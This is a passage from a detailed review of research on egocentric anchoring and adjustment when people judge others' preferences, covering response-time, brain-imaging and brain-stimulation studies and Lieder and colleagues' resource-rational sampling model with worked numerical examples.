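The design also does not show which judgement came to mind first. Someone who started with an impression of the stranger and then moved towards their own taste would get the same scores as someone who did the reverse, because the difference between 4 and 2 is the same in either direction. A person could also start from what most people like. Since most people's tastes are fairly ordinary, the distance from that starting point to their judgement of the stranger would often be close to the self–other discrepancy.

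The brain can keep track of two people's preferences at once, so signs of a person's own preference during a judgement about someone else do not show that the judgement started from that preference. In *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) found that neighbouring medial prefrontal regions represent a person's own choices and a partner's, and swap roles when the person chooses for the partner.

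### The missing delay

Serial adjustment takes time, so people should have answered more slowly when the discrepancy was larger. Epley and colleagues had seen such a delay with sarcastic messages. In the scanner, however, response time did not rise significantly with discrepancy (P = 0.11, above psychologists' usual threshold of 0.05).

Tamir and Mitchell attributed the lack of a significant delay to the short time participants had to answer, which left little room for response times to differ. This is plausible, and a P value of 0.11 is not evidence that there was no delay. But a short window should also interfere with adjustment. People who ran out of time would have stopped nearer their own answer, and those who reached a discrepancy of 3 must have finished all their steps before the window closed.

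Participants did not spend much longer on questions with large discrepancies, so longer processing is less likely to explain the greater MPFC signal. The signal builds up over several seconds, and a region that stays active for longer usually gives a larger one. Without that difference in time, the activity seems to have been more intense, not just longer. This is a little awkward for a theory in which larger adjustments consist of more successive steps.

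The two researchers then tested response times directly in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (2013). In three studies, participants reported their own attitudes and judged those of another person who was similar or dissimilar to them. Response time now rose steadily with discrepancy, but only when the other person was similar.

Epley and his co-authors had expected people to make little use of their own view when judging someone very different, so the exception is compatible with their model. *We Readily Anchor Upon Others*, by Willard and Markman, summarizes several explanations that Tamir and Mitchell offered for it. People may rely on stereotypes of dissimilar others or decide that their own views are no guide. They might also start from their own view and not adjust at all, although they would then expect a person described as unlike them to share their attitudes.

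In *Self-projection as anchoring-and-adjustment processes*, Ishii, Takezawa and Tateno (2014) ran three experiments on preferences and found the same limit. Participants took longer when their judgement of the other person differed from their own preference, but only if that person was similar to them. They were not slower on those questions when they judged themselves.

*Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* reports three later studies that varied the tasks and the people whom participants judged. The results of the first two were consistent with Tamir and Mitchell's. In the third, response time also rose with discrepancy for dissimilar people. The paper suggests that people may rely on their own preferences whenever they know little about someone, however similar that person seems.

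### Slow answers without adjustment

As with the sarcastic messages, the slower answers could come from indecision. Hutcherson (2019), in *Applying the DDM*, explains how using the drift diffusion model, in which evidence for "yes" or "no" builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The weaker the evidence, the longer people take and the less consistent their answers are, so they may say yes on one occasion and no on the next.

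Suppose you have no clear opinion about a food, and must decide whether to eat it and whether a similar person would. You may well give different answers even if you think about both questions in the same way, and you will answer both slowly. If you love the food, you will probably say yes to both quickly. When researchers sort the answers into "same" and "different", the foods people are unsure about fall mostly into the "different" group, so its answers are slower on average.

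The size of this effect can be estimated from one of the team's simulations, in which a chooser with a clear liking for a food gives the less likely answer 13% of the time and takes 1.56 seconds on average. By a rough calculation, the same chooser would take about 1.87 seconds over a food that is a toss-up. Two answers about the clear food will differ 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13), and two answers about the toss-up will differ half the time. If half the foods are of each kind, the average time is about 1.77 seconds for differing answers and 1.68 for matching ones, a gap of nearly a tenth of a second without any anchor or adjustment.

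In *Accounting for Taste*, Harris, Clithero and Hutcherson (2018) tested this explanation with choices that had real consequences. They had described the set-up on an earlier poster, *A Multi-Attribute Neurocomputational Model Explains Divergent Choices for Self and Others* (2016). The 38 participants had not eaten for three hours. They rated foods for taste and health, then made 200 choices each for themselves and for two partners whom they had seen on video. One partner cared mainly about taste, like most of the participants, and the other was a healthy eater who avoided added sugar. At the end, the researchers carried out one randomly selected choice for each person.

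Participants took longer when their choice for a partner differed from their choice for themselves, as the adjustment account predicts. But simulated choosers who used the partner's preferences from the start showed the same delay.

The team then compared this simple model with three models in which people begin with their own preferences and shift to the partner's. The shift came after a delay in one model, gradually in another, and gradually after a delay in the third. The researchers scored each model on how well it fitted a participant's choices and response times, with a penalty for extra parameters. An *Appendix* written for the paper's reviewers gives the results. By the stricter of two scoring rules, the simple model was best for 36 of the 38 participants when they chose for the similar partner, and for 32 when they chose for the healthy eater. By the more lenient rule, it was best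 for 28 and 24 participants. For the similar partner, the lenient score summed over all participants was very slightly better for the model with a delayed shift.

The simulations also show that any self-centred phase must have been short. If a chooser starts with a clear liking for a food and switches after 0.3 seconds to an equally clear dislike on the partner's behalf, answers that differ from the chooser's own take about half a second longer than those that match. The participants' delay was only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which would require a switch after about a tenth of a second.

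This comparison is weakest for the similar partner, where the adjustment account makes its clearest prediction. Participants gave taste about four times as much weight as health when choosing for themselves, and they also relied mostly on taste when choosing for the similar partner. Switching from one set of preferences to the other would therefore have changed little, and the data can hardly reveal whether it happened. For the healthy eater, they gave health six times as much weight as taste, so an early self-centred phase should have been much easier to detect. But according to the 2013 results, people don't adjust from their own view when the other person is very different, so the absence of that phase is unsurprising.

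Hutcherson's explanation also accounts for the difference between similar and dissimilar people. If a similar person has nearly the same tastes as you, the answers you give for them will differ from your own mostly on foods you are unsure about, and those answers will be slow. But you can quickly say that a dissimilar person, such as a healthy eater, would refuse a doughnut you would love.

However, uncertainty about the items can't easily explain why Ishii and colleagues' participants were not slower when judging themselves. Anyone who hesitates because their own preference is unclear should hesitate in both tasks. A defender of the drift diffusion account could reply that people are more cautious when they answer for someone else. Harris and colleagues did find signs of this caution, in the form of a higher threshold for answering.

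### Friends, relatives and people who resemble them

Tamir and Mitchell's participants judged strangers, and Epley and colleagues had expected their anchoring-and-adjustment model to apply less to family and close friends. *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others* (Wang, Simpson and Todd, 2023) reports eight experiments in which participants judged people they already knew, who varied in how similar and how familiar they were. Participants again took longer to answer the more their answers for the other person differed from their own, and Wang and colleagues concluded that people start from themselves even when they judge someone they know. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that people use their own preferences mainly when they know little about the other person.

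Willard and Markman asked whether a close friend or relative can be the anchor. They had 48 students at the University of Texas describe someone important to them, then rate themselves and that person on 80 items, such as "fears speaking in public", using a nine-point scale. At least a week later, the students read profiles of two strangers and rated each on the same items. The researchers had secretly based one profile on the student's own description of the important person and the other on a different student's description.

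For the profile based on the student's own friend or relative, answers took longer the further they were from the answer given for that person, and less time the further they were from the student's own answer. Willard and Markman concluded that the students had started from the friend or relative and adjusted away.

These two results are less independent than they look, because the analysis included only the 1,310 of 3,827 trials on which the student and the important person were more than two points apart. Any answer between theirs gets closer to one as it moves away from the other. If your own answer is 2 and your mother's is 8, an answer of 7 for the stranger is one point from hers and five from yours, and an answer of 5 is three points from each. The students may therefore have shown a single tendency to answer more slowly when their answer did not fit the obvious resemblance. Weak evidence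 about the stranger could cause that without adjustment.

The other profile gives a clearer test of the self as an anchor because it was not designed to resemble the student or the important person. Response time for this profile was unrelated to how far the answers were from the student's own. Tamir and Mitchell's result for dissimilar people would predict this if the students saw the stranger as unlike them.

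On half of the trials, the students had to remember two digits while they answered. On those trials, their answers for the unrelated stranger were about a quarter of a point closer to their own. The shift was smaller and not quite significant for the stranger who resembled their friend or relative. This fits the idea that adjusting away from oneself takes effort, although replications with numerical anchors found no effect of mental load. The journal version, *Anchoring on Self and Others During Social Inferences* (2017), also reports that students took longer to answer the more their answers differed from those for the important person.

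### Weights and time limits

In *Cue Sources and Cue Utilization Patterns of Social Mentalizing during Two-Person Interactions*, Dai, Li and Jia (2023) object that relating response time to discrepancy cannot show how much weight people give to each piece of information. They had 48 students play a spot-the-difference game in pairs. Each player searched two pictures for ten seconds, then watched a recording of the partner doing the same and predicted how many of the five differences the partner would find in 20 seconds.

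Players' predictions depended on both the partner's score and their own. Each extra difference a player had found raised their prediction by 0.56 if they had found more than the partner, but by only 0.19 if they had found fewer. Dai and colleagues interpret this as adjustment from one's own performance. But a player would make the same predictions by taking a weighted average of the two scores, with weights that depend on who did better. A player's own score is also reasonable evidence about the partner's, because it reflects how hard the pictures are.

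Time limits test the adjustment account more directly than response times do, because the experimenter decides how long people have. *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences* reports two studies of how much American-style liberals and conservatives assume that members of their own political group are like them. The two groups did not differ under time pressure. With enough time, liberals assumed less similarity than conservatives, which suggests that both groups started from the same assumption and liberals then adjusted further from it.

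Hutcherson's objection does not apply here because doubtful questions would be equally common with and without a time limit. Weighted integration remains possible, because liberals with more time may think of more ways their allies differ from them and give those differences more weight.

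## Later brain studies: timing, stimulation and other readings of the signal

The claim that egocentric anchoring "has a neurological basis" can mean three things. The first is that activity in some part of the brain correlates with a feature of the judgement, as MPFC activity did with self–other discrepancy in Tamir and Mitchell's scans. Such correlates are much easier to find than causes or mechanisms. The second is that a region has a causal role. If it helps people move away from their own view, disrupting it should leave their judgements closer to that view. The third is that researchers have found the mechanism itself, a brain process that starts from the person's own answer and shifts it in steps.

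### The order of events

Tan, Daitch and colleagues (2022), in *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing*, recorded brain activity in 16 epilepsy patients to within a few milliseconds, precisely enough to show the order of events that functional MRI misses. Surgeons had placed electrodes on the surface of the patients' brains before treatment. The patients answered true or false to statements such as "I am honest" and "My neighbor is honest", thinking of the same neighbour throughout, and to sums such as "9 + 86 = 95".

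Participants took 2.4 seconds on average to judge themselves and 2.8 seconds to judge the neighbour. Both kinds of judgement produced the same sequence of activity, which began in the visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds, reached regions towards the back and side of the brain after about 300, and reached the MPFC after 465 to 540. Of the sites that responded to these judgements, 97% responded to both kinds, and activity did not start significantly earlier for either. In dorsal MPFC, however, activity peaked 189 milliseconds later for the neighbour and lasted 130 milliseconds longer, but it was no stronger.

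Tan and colleagues suggest that people may use the extra time to adjust, using themselves as the anchor. Their result also helps explain how Tamir and Mitchell found a stronger MPFC signal without a significant delay in the answers. The differences Tan and colleagues found remained after they controlled for response time, so dorsal MPFC can apparently stay active longer without an equal delay in the answers, and this longer activity would strengthen the functional MRI signal.

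The extra time may not reflect adjustment, though. People know more about themselves than about their neighbours, so they may need longer to think of evidence about a neighbour's honesty. If the extra time does reflect adjustment, activity should last longest when the answer for the neighbour differs from the answer for oneself, but Tan and colleagues did not test this. The shared sequence is also ambiguous, because a patient who thought "I am honest" before considering the neighbour would use the same sites as one who considered the neighbour directly.

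### Disrupting dorsal MPFC

In *Self-Other Mergence in the Frontal Cortex during Cooperation and Competition* (Wittmann, Kolling and colleagues, 2016), 24 people played short reaction-time games in a scanner, believing that two other people were playing too. Before each round they predicted their own score and another player's, who was their partner in some rounds and their opponent in others. Afterwards they saw everyone's scores, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

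Participants used the other player's past scores, which were the best guide to that player's next one, but their own past scores also influenced the prediction. When they had been doing well, they expected more of a partner and less of an opponent. Wittmann and colleagues call this self–other mergence, and liken it to anchoring when people cooperate and to the reverse of anchoring when they compete. Insufficient adjustment could explain the predictions about partners but not those about opponents, because stopping too early leaves an estimate too close to the anchor, not too far from it. Mergence also worked in the other direction, with people rating their own ability higher when they had a good partner, which is not egocentric bias.

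Area 9, in dorsal MPFC, responded more strongly in competition than in cooperation, both to the other player's performance and to the participant's own. The larger this difference in a person's brain, the more their own scores influenced their predictions about the other player (a correlation of 0.43). This could mean that area 9 mixes up information about the two people, or that it keeps the information apart and has to work harder in people who are prone to mixing it up.

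Wittmann, Trudel and colleagues (2021), *Causal manipulation of self-other mergence in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex*, tried to settle this by disrupting the region. They gave 28 people 40 seconds of magnetic pulses over dorsal MPFC, which make the cells there less excitable for about half an hour. Another 28 received the pulses over the vertex, the top of the head, where the earlier study had found no relevant activity. Everyone played the game in the scanner twice, once after the pulses and once without them.

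Pulses over dorsal MPFC weakened its response to the participant's own performance, mainly in competition, and increased mergence in predictions about the other player. Pulses over the vertex did not increase mergence, and the difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.012). Wittmann and colleagues concluded that people tend to merge themselves with others and that dorsal MPFC helps to keep them separate.

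This is the most direct evidence that dorsal MPFC has a causal role, and the adjustment account needs evidence of this kind. However, Wittmann and colleagues measured mergence as the influence of a person's own scores on predictions about partners minus their influence on predictions about opponents. Mergence could therefore rise because people judged partners as more like themselves, opponents as less like themselves, or both. Only the change for partners would be a stronger egocentric bias. Also, people whose brain signal changed more did not show larger changes in their predictions, although 28 people are too few to rule out such a link.

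The experiment does not show that people adjust in steps either. If dorsal MPFC sets how much weight people give to their own performance and to the other player's, disrupting it would have the same effect.

Brain damage is a cruder test because it usually affects several regions. Frith (2007), in *The social brain?*, cites several studies in which groups of patients with prefrontal damage did badly at mentalizing, but also a patient with damage restricted to the MPFC who did not do badly. Otti, Wohlschlaeger and Noll-Hussong (2015), in *Is the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Necessary for Theory of Mind?*, scanned 20 healthy people as they watched animated triangles that seemed to coax or mock one another. The MPFC did not respond more to these films than to films of random movement. Where earlier studies had found an extra response in the MPFC, the data were four to six times more likely if there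 was no extra response than if it was as strong as the one in a region near the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

Otti and colleagues suggest that the MPFC contributes to thinking about oneself, which often accompanies mentalizing but isn't part of it. Watching triangles gives people little reason to consult their own views, so Otti and colleagues' result is compatible with the MPFC playing a role when people guess a stranger's tastes, the kind of judgement in which egocentric anchoring should occur.

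### Correcting for one's own feelings and viewpoint

People can also anchor on what they feel at that moment. Silani and colleagues (2013), in *Right Supramarginal Gyrus Is Crucial to Overcome Emotional Egocentricity Bias*, had people judge how pleasant a touch was for someone else while they felt a pleasant or unpleasant touch themselves. Their own sensation biased the judgement. When the two people's sensations conflicted, the right supramarginal gyrus, a fold of the parietal lobe close to the temporoparietal junction, became more active. Disrupting it with magnetic pulses increased the bias.

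Silani and colleagues also found a larger bias when the touch was briefer. This resembles the effect of time pressure on judgements of sarcastic messages and fits the idea that correction takes time. But a briefer touch also gives people less time to take in what the other person is feeling, so they may rely more on their own sensation without adjusting from it.

Later evidence for the region's role is mixed. In *How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?*, 47 adults received either a weak electric current over the right supramarginal gyrus or a sham treatment. They then judged the emotions on faces after a situation had evoked a matching or conflicting emotion in them. Their own emotions biased their answers, but the study found no conclusive evidence that the current changed this bias in general. The current seemed to reduce the bias for fearful faces and increase it for happy ones.

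The region's connections may matter more than how active it is. The University of Vienna's *New paper on human emotional egocentricity published in Neurobiology of Aging* summarizes a 2022 study by Federica Riva, Silani and others, in which older adults were more biased than young adults and adolescents. Weaker communication between the supramarginal gyrus and areas that process touch partly accounted for the difference.

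Research on the temporoparietal junction has mostly tested whether people can work out what someone else sees. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction*, van Elk, Duizer and colleagues (2016) asked people to imagine their own body in the position of a figure on a screen. A current intended to make the region more excitable slowed their answers, but only in the first half of the experiment, while the current was on. By contrast, Nobusako, Nishi and colleagues (2017) reported in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Temporoparietal Junction and Inferior Frontal Cortex* that stimulation improved perspective taking.

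*Stimulation of the Social Brain Improves Perspective Selection in Older Adults* compared stimulation of the temporoparietal junction with stimulation of dorsal MPFC. Without stimulation, participants' own view interfered more with judgements about another person's view than the reverse. Stimulating either region reduced the interference by a similar amount in both directions. If these regions only moved people away from an egocentric anchor, stimulation should have helped mainly when they judged the other person's view. The result fits better with a general ability to concentrate on whichever perspective the task requires, though the statistical support for the effect was weak.

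### Similar people, dissimilar people and uncertainty

Other experiments suggest different explanations for Tamir and Mitchell's MPFC signal. One is that the MPFC responds to the kind of person being judged rather than to how far an estimate has moved. In Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006), *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, participants read about two people, one with liberal views and one with conservative views, and guessed things such as whether each would enjoy having a roommate from another country. Ventral MPFC was more active when participants judged the person who resembled them, and a dorsal region was more active when they judged the one who did not.

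Mitchell, who later worked with Tamir on the discrepancy study, suggested that people may consult their own minds about someone similar and use some other method for someone dissimilar. This suits anchoring, but it makes the later result harder to interpret. Activity in dorsal MPFC, the part that the 2006 study linked to dissimilar people, rose in step with discrepancy. If a participant found a stranger less similar as the questions went on, or less similar on certain topics, the dorsal signal could reflect a switch to the other method instead of a longer adjustment from their own answer.

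Uncertainty could explain both findings. Jenkins and Mitchell (2009), in *Mentalizing under Uncertainty*, argued that people usually have to guess at others' mental states from incomplete evidence. They found that the MPFC was more active when a story left someone's mental state open than when it settled the question. According to Neuroscience News, Dilara Berkay and Jenkins have since found that uncertainty was associated with dorsal MPFC activity in all three categories of task they examined. Questions about other minds are usually more uncertain than the questions researchers compare them with, so some activity that looks specific to social thinking may come from uncertainty.

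A 2013 review, *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active*, points out that we may find it especially hard to predict the minds of people who are distant from us or competing with us. This would explain why dorsal MPFC responds more to dissimilar people, and why area 9 was more active during competition than cooperation in Wittmann's first study.

However, there are different kinds of uncertainty. *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* reports a study in which 28 people watched someone else judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and estimated how unsure that person was. Activity in dorsal MPFC tracked the part of these estimates that task difficulty and the other person's speed did not explain. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked participants' uncertainty about their own estimates. Tamir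 and Mitchell's participants would have had this second kind of uncertainty, about whether their own guesses were right. This makes uncertainty a less convincing explanation of their result, unless doubts about a stranger's tastes affect the brain differently from doubts about a stranger's confidence.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex activity predicts the accuracy in estimating others' preferences*, could check whether participants' guesses were right. They showed 22 women photographs of nine other women for three seconds each, and asked how much each of the nine liked certain films and foods. Participants guessed correctly whether the women liked or disliked an item 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. More accurate participants had more dorsal MPFC activity when judging the others than when judging themselves. Those who relied more on their own preferences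 had more ventral MPFC activity.

This pattern fits anchoring and adjustment quite well, with ventral MPFC supplying a person's own preference and dorsal MPFC helping to correct it. It fits weighted integration equally well, since ventral MPFC could reflect the weight on one's own preference and dorsal MPFC the weight on clues about the other person. The comparison was between participants, so it does not show that dorsal MPFC became more active whenever someone made a larger correction.

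The participants' guesses had an average correlation of 0.52 with their own preferences, but 0.65 with what they thought most people liked. Some participants may have anchored on the taste of the general public instead of their own, then adjusted towards the woman in the photograph.

### Defending one's own opinion

*Disconfirmation Modulates the Neural Correlates of the False Consensus Effect*, by Welborn and Lieberman, reports MPFC activity that seems to point in the opposite direction from Tamir and Mitchell's. In the study, 28 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each estimated an ordinary student's attitude there to about 99 social and political issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used only issues on which the participant's own attitude was at least 15 points from the student average. They measured bias as the error in the direction of the participant's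 own attitude. If the average was 50, a participant whose own attitude was 80 and who guessed 62 would have a bias of 12.

For a third of the issues, participants saw the attitude of another student who nearly agreed with them. For another third they saw the attitude of a student who disagreed, and for the rest they saw nothing. The other students' answers were invented. The average bias was 19 points after agreement, 10 with no information and 8 after disagreement.

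After disagreement, parts of the MPFC and other regions involved in mentalizing and assessing value were more active on issues where participants were more biased. There was no such relationship in the other two conditions. Welborn and Lieberman argue that a challenge motivates people to defend the idea that most others agree with them, and that the extra activity reflects this effort. They say that if the MPFC had been helping people correct their estimates impartially, it should have been more active when bias was smaller. Adjustment away from oneself would also predict more activity when bias is smaller.

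But variation in the size of the disagreement could produce the same pattern. The other student's supposed attitude was always within five points of the true average. On an issue with an average of 40, someone whose own attitude was 90 therefore saw a gap of about 50 points and had room for a bias of up to 50. If their attitude was 60, both figures would be about 20. Large gaps would tend to go with large biases, and the MPFC may respond to the gap, whether or not the person is defending an opinion. The analysis related brain activity to bias without separating bias from the size of the gap. The relationship would also disappear, as it did, when participants saw no answer from another student or one close to their own, because they then saw no large gap.

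This reading also makes the result more similar to Tamir and Mitchell's, which could likewise reflect conflict between a person's own view and the evidence about someone else's view.

The choice of issues also affects how to interpret the bias. When a student's attitude is far from the average, giving it even the small weight it deserves as evidence moves the estimate away from the average, which counts as bias. Some of the 10-point bias that participants showed without information may therefore come from reasonable guesses. They were still 8 points off after seeing an answer close to the true average, which is harder to justify, though one student's answer is weak evidence.

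### People and numbers

These experiments all concern judgements about people, so they do not show whether the brain adjusts from one's own opinion in the same way as from a number. To find out, researchers could scan the same participants while they guess a stranger's tastes and while they estimate quantities for which they generate their own anchor, such as the freezing point of vodka. If the mechanism is shared, activity in the same region should rise with distance from the starting point in both tasks. The researchers would need to measure how sure participants were of each answer, because uncertainty could also produce a shared signal.

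Even a shared signal would not show whether people adjust in steps. To test this, researchers would need to track the estimate as it changes. They could first learn which patterns of activity correspond to each point on a scale, then use fast recordings like those of Tan and colleagues to look for these patterns during a single judgement. If people adjust in steps, someone who likes camping a great deal but guesses that a stranger dislikes it should first show the pattern for "like a lot", then the patterns for the points in between. With weighted integration, the pattern for the final answer could emerge without the others appearing in order.

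## Why adjustment stops early: the sampling model of Lieder and colleagues

If people do adjust in steps, something has to explain why they stop too soon. Epley and his colleagues thought that people settle for the first estimate that seems good enough. Falk Lieder and his co-authors, who build mathematical models of thinking, argue instead that people stop because each step takes time. The first few steps improve an estimate more than later ones do, so someone who values their time will stop while the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

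Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) first put this idea into mathematical form in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) extended the model in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* and compared it with ten findings about anchoring. They call such behaviour resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity.

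### How the model works

You probably don't know the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest, but you find some temperatures more believable than others. The model represents this with a belief distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value.

The obvious approach would be to look over the whole distribution and report the middle. The model assumes that people can't do this. They can only keep one estimate in mind, think of an alternative and compare how believable the two are. Statisticians use a procedure with the same restriction, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated distributions on a computer. Lieder and his co-authors used it as a model of adjustment:

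1. Start with the anchor as your estimate.
2. Draw a possible adjustment at random from the proposal distribution. This distribution is symmetric around zero, so moving up by a certain amount is as likely as moving down by the same amount.
3. If the new value is more believable than your current estimate, adopt it. If it is less believable, adopt it with a probability equal to its believability divided by that of the current estimate. Otherwise keep the current estimate.
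4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then report your estimate.

This rule, which sometimes accepts a worse value, ensures that after enough steps the chance of ending on any value equals the probability the person gives it, whatever the starting value. The model therefore fits earlier findings that people's guesses about everyday quantities vary a lot, roughly as if each guess were a random draw from a sensible belief distribution.

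Statisticians usually discard the early values from this procedure, called the burn-in, because the starting point still influences them. Lieder and colleagues propose that people answer during the burn-in, which biases their answers towards the anchor.

The proposal distribution contains no information about the right answer. Half of the adjustments that come to mind go the wrong way, and only the comparison in step 3 steers the estimate toward the right answer. Epley and Gilovich assumed instead that people know which way to adjust.

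### An example with five values

Suppose the answer must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and you give these values belief weights of 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1, so you think 3 is the most likely answer, with a probability of 4/10. Your anchor is 5. Each proposed adjustment is one up or one down, with equal probability, and you reject any that would take you outside the range.

On the first step, you consider 4 or 6. You reject 6 and stay at 5, but you accept 4 because it is twice as believable as 5. After one step, you are at 5 or 4, with a probability of 0.5 each. If you are at 4, you next consider 3, which you always accept, or 5, which you accept half the time because it is half as believable as 4. After two steps, the probabilities are 0.375 for 5, 0.375 for 4 and 0.25 for 3.

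The table shows how the bias and expected error change with more steps. The bias is the average estimate minus 3. The expected error is the average distance between your estimate and the true value, if each value is as likely to be true as you believe. Each step carries a penalty of 0.15, in the same units as the error.

| Steps | Average estimate | Bias | Expected error | Error plus time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
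| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.13 | 1.13 | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.85 |

Two steps give the lowest total cost, so a resource-rational person stops there, with a bias of 1.125. A third step would reduce the expected error by 0.10 but cost 0.15.

Rewards and time pressure change the best number of steps. If the penalty for errors doubles, a third step is worth taking, and the bias falls to 0.84. If the penalty for time doubles, the best number is one, and the bias rises to 1.5.

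In this model, the values you might consider at each step follow a symmetric distribution, which is centred on the anchor at the first step and on your current estimate at later steps. Your beliefs are also symmetric in this example, but around 3. Your possible estimates after two steps are not symmetric around the anchor, since none is above 5.

A symmetric proposal distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve. The 2012 paper used one, but the simulations in the 2017 paper drew the size of each adjustment from a Poisson distribution, in which sizes cluster around an average. If that average is large, most candidates lie some distance above or below the current estimate, and few lie close to it.

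### How many steps are worth taking

In the example, the expected error can never fall below 1.2, because a random draw from your beliefs will often miss the true value. The error above that minimum halves with each step, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Lieder and his co-authors argue that the model has this property under fairly general conditions. If the avoidable error starts at *M* and each step multiplies it by *r*, the total cost after *t* steps, at a cost of *c* per step, is

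*M* × *r*^*t* + *c* × *t*

plus the minimum error, which doesn't depend on *t*. This total is lowest when

*t* = log(*c* / (*M* × log(1/*r*))) / log *r*

With *M* = 0.8, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.15, the formula gives 1.9 steps, which agrees with the table. (The version printed in the 2012 paper contains an extra *M*, probably a misprint, since it doesn't agree with the paper's own formula for the remaining bias.)

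Lieder and colleagues assumed bell-shaped beliefs and calculated the best number of steps for a wide range of costs. It was usually about ten or fewer, whereas statisticians often run the same algorithm for thousands of steps.

At the best number of steps, the remaining avoidable error is *c* / log(1/*r*), which doesn't depend on *M*. So if people could choose the best number of steps for each question, they would take more steps from a distant anchor and end up with about the same error as from a near one. Lieder and his co-authors predict instead that bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the correct value. This requires people to take the same number of steps whether the anchor is near or far, so in their 2017 paper they assume that people choose a number that works best on average for the kind of questions they face.

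### A set number of steps or a good enough estimate

*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* explained insufficient adjustment by satisficing, in which people stop once their current estimate seems plausible. In the sampling model, the number of steps is fixed in advance, so a person may stop on a value they find quite implausible.

Suppose that a satisficer accepts any value with a belief weight of at least 2. They always stop at 4 if they start from 5, and at 2 if they start from 1. If they start from 4, they don't move. Under the sampling model, someone who takes two steps from 4 gives an average estimate of 3.56. People can therefore adjust from a believable anchor and remain biased towards it. This removes the older theory's problem with believable anchors, such as Northcraft and Neale's house prices.

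Lieder and his co-authors also object that no single standard of plausibility suits every question. If you know very little about a quantity, you give a small probability to every value, so a strict standard would keep you adjusting for ever. A standard loose enough to let you stop would also let you accept almost anything on a question you know well. A satisficer could avoid this by judging each value against the most plausible one, but would first have to find that value.

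The two models also predict different paths to an answer. A satisficer moves in one direction, while a sampler sometimes goes back towards the anchor, mostly when the current estimate is already fairly believable. The one-directional steps that Frech and colleagues recorded in price negotiations fit satisficing better. However, negotiators have tactical reasons not to reverse a concession, and people may not record adjustments they considered and rejected.

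### Ten findings about anchoring

The 2012 paper first tested the model on six questions from Epley and Gilovich's research, such as the freezing point of vodka and the time Mars takes to orbit the sun. The model had one adjustable number, the penalty for a step relative to the penalty for an error, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with how far people had adjusted. But the researchers centred the belief distribution for each question on the correct answer, which the participants didn't know. They also used a typical step of ten units for every question, which is large for a temperature and small for Mars's 687-day year.

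For the 2017 paper, they measured beliefs directly. For each quantity, 30 people online gave the lowest and highest values they thought realistic, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within their range. The researchers turned these answers into a bell-shaped belief distribution for each quantity. They then fitted the size and number of steps people took to the results of earlier experiments. The table compares the simulations with those results.

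| Finding | Model | Earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People adjust too little from provided anchors | Average anchoring index of 0.53 | 0.48 |
| They adjust too little from self-generated anchors | 80.6% of the way to the correct value | 81.0% |
| Mental load reduces adjustment | From 102% to 83% | From 101% to 72% |
| Estimates rise steadily with the anchor | Yes | Yes, but less than in the model for the highest anchor |
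| Anchoring is stronger when people are less certain | Correlation of 0.59 between uncertainty and anchoring | Correlation of −0.68 between confidence and anchoring |
| People who know more resist the anchor | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards increase adjustment from self-generated anchors but not provided ones | 13 points more and no change | 33 points more and no reliable change |
| Warnings do the same | 30 points more and 12.5 points more | An increase and no reliable change |
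| Rewards help more if people know the direction | Effect 6% larger | Effect 21% larger |
| Rewards help more if the anchor is implausible | 17.8 units more adjustment, against 0.8 for plausible anchors | Same pattern |

The model explains the effect of mental load by assuming that each step takes more effort under load, so people take fewer. Most of the other results depend on the shape of people's beliefs. If you know little about a quantity, neighbouring values seem about equally believable, so you accept many steps in the wrong direction. In the worked example, giving all five values equal weight would raise the bias after two steps from 1.125 to 1.25.

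This also explains why rewards have different effects with self-generated and provided anchors. If the anchor in the example is 3, extra steps make the estimate more variable but leave its average at 3, so a reward that makes people think longer doesn't visibly change the average. The surveys suggested that people knew more about the quantities used with self-generated anchors. The median ratio of the squared best guess to the squared uncertainty was 21 for those quantities and 4.6 for the ones used with provided anchors. Rewards could therefore have made people take more steps from both kinds of anchor but changed their estimates much less when the anchor was provided. Simmons and colleagues had given a similar explanation, but in theirs people think about which direction to adjust in, which the sampling model doesn't require.

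The match with the earlier experiments is weaker evidence than the table may suggest, because Lieder and colleagues fitted the number of steps separately for most experiments, with values ranging from 5 to 1,000. They point out that a few large steps can have the same effect as many small ones, so the individual numbers don't mean much. They also argue that the general patterns follow from the structure of the model, whatever the numbers. That argument is fair for rewards and uncertainty, but it also means that the model must predict effects of load and warnings, which the replications by Röseler and by Smith and Norris didn't find.

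### Waiting for the bus

Earlier experiments could not separate bias towards an anchor from people's mistaken beliefs. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, therefore designed a task in which they controlled what people knew and could vary the penalties for taking time and for making errors independently.

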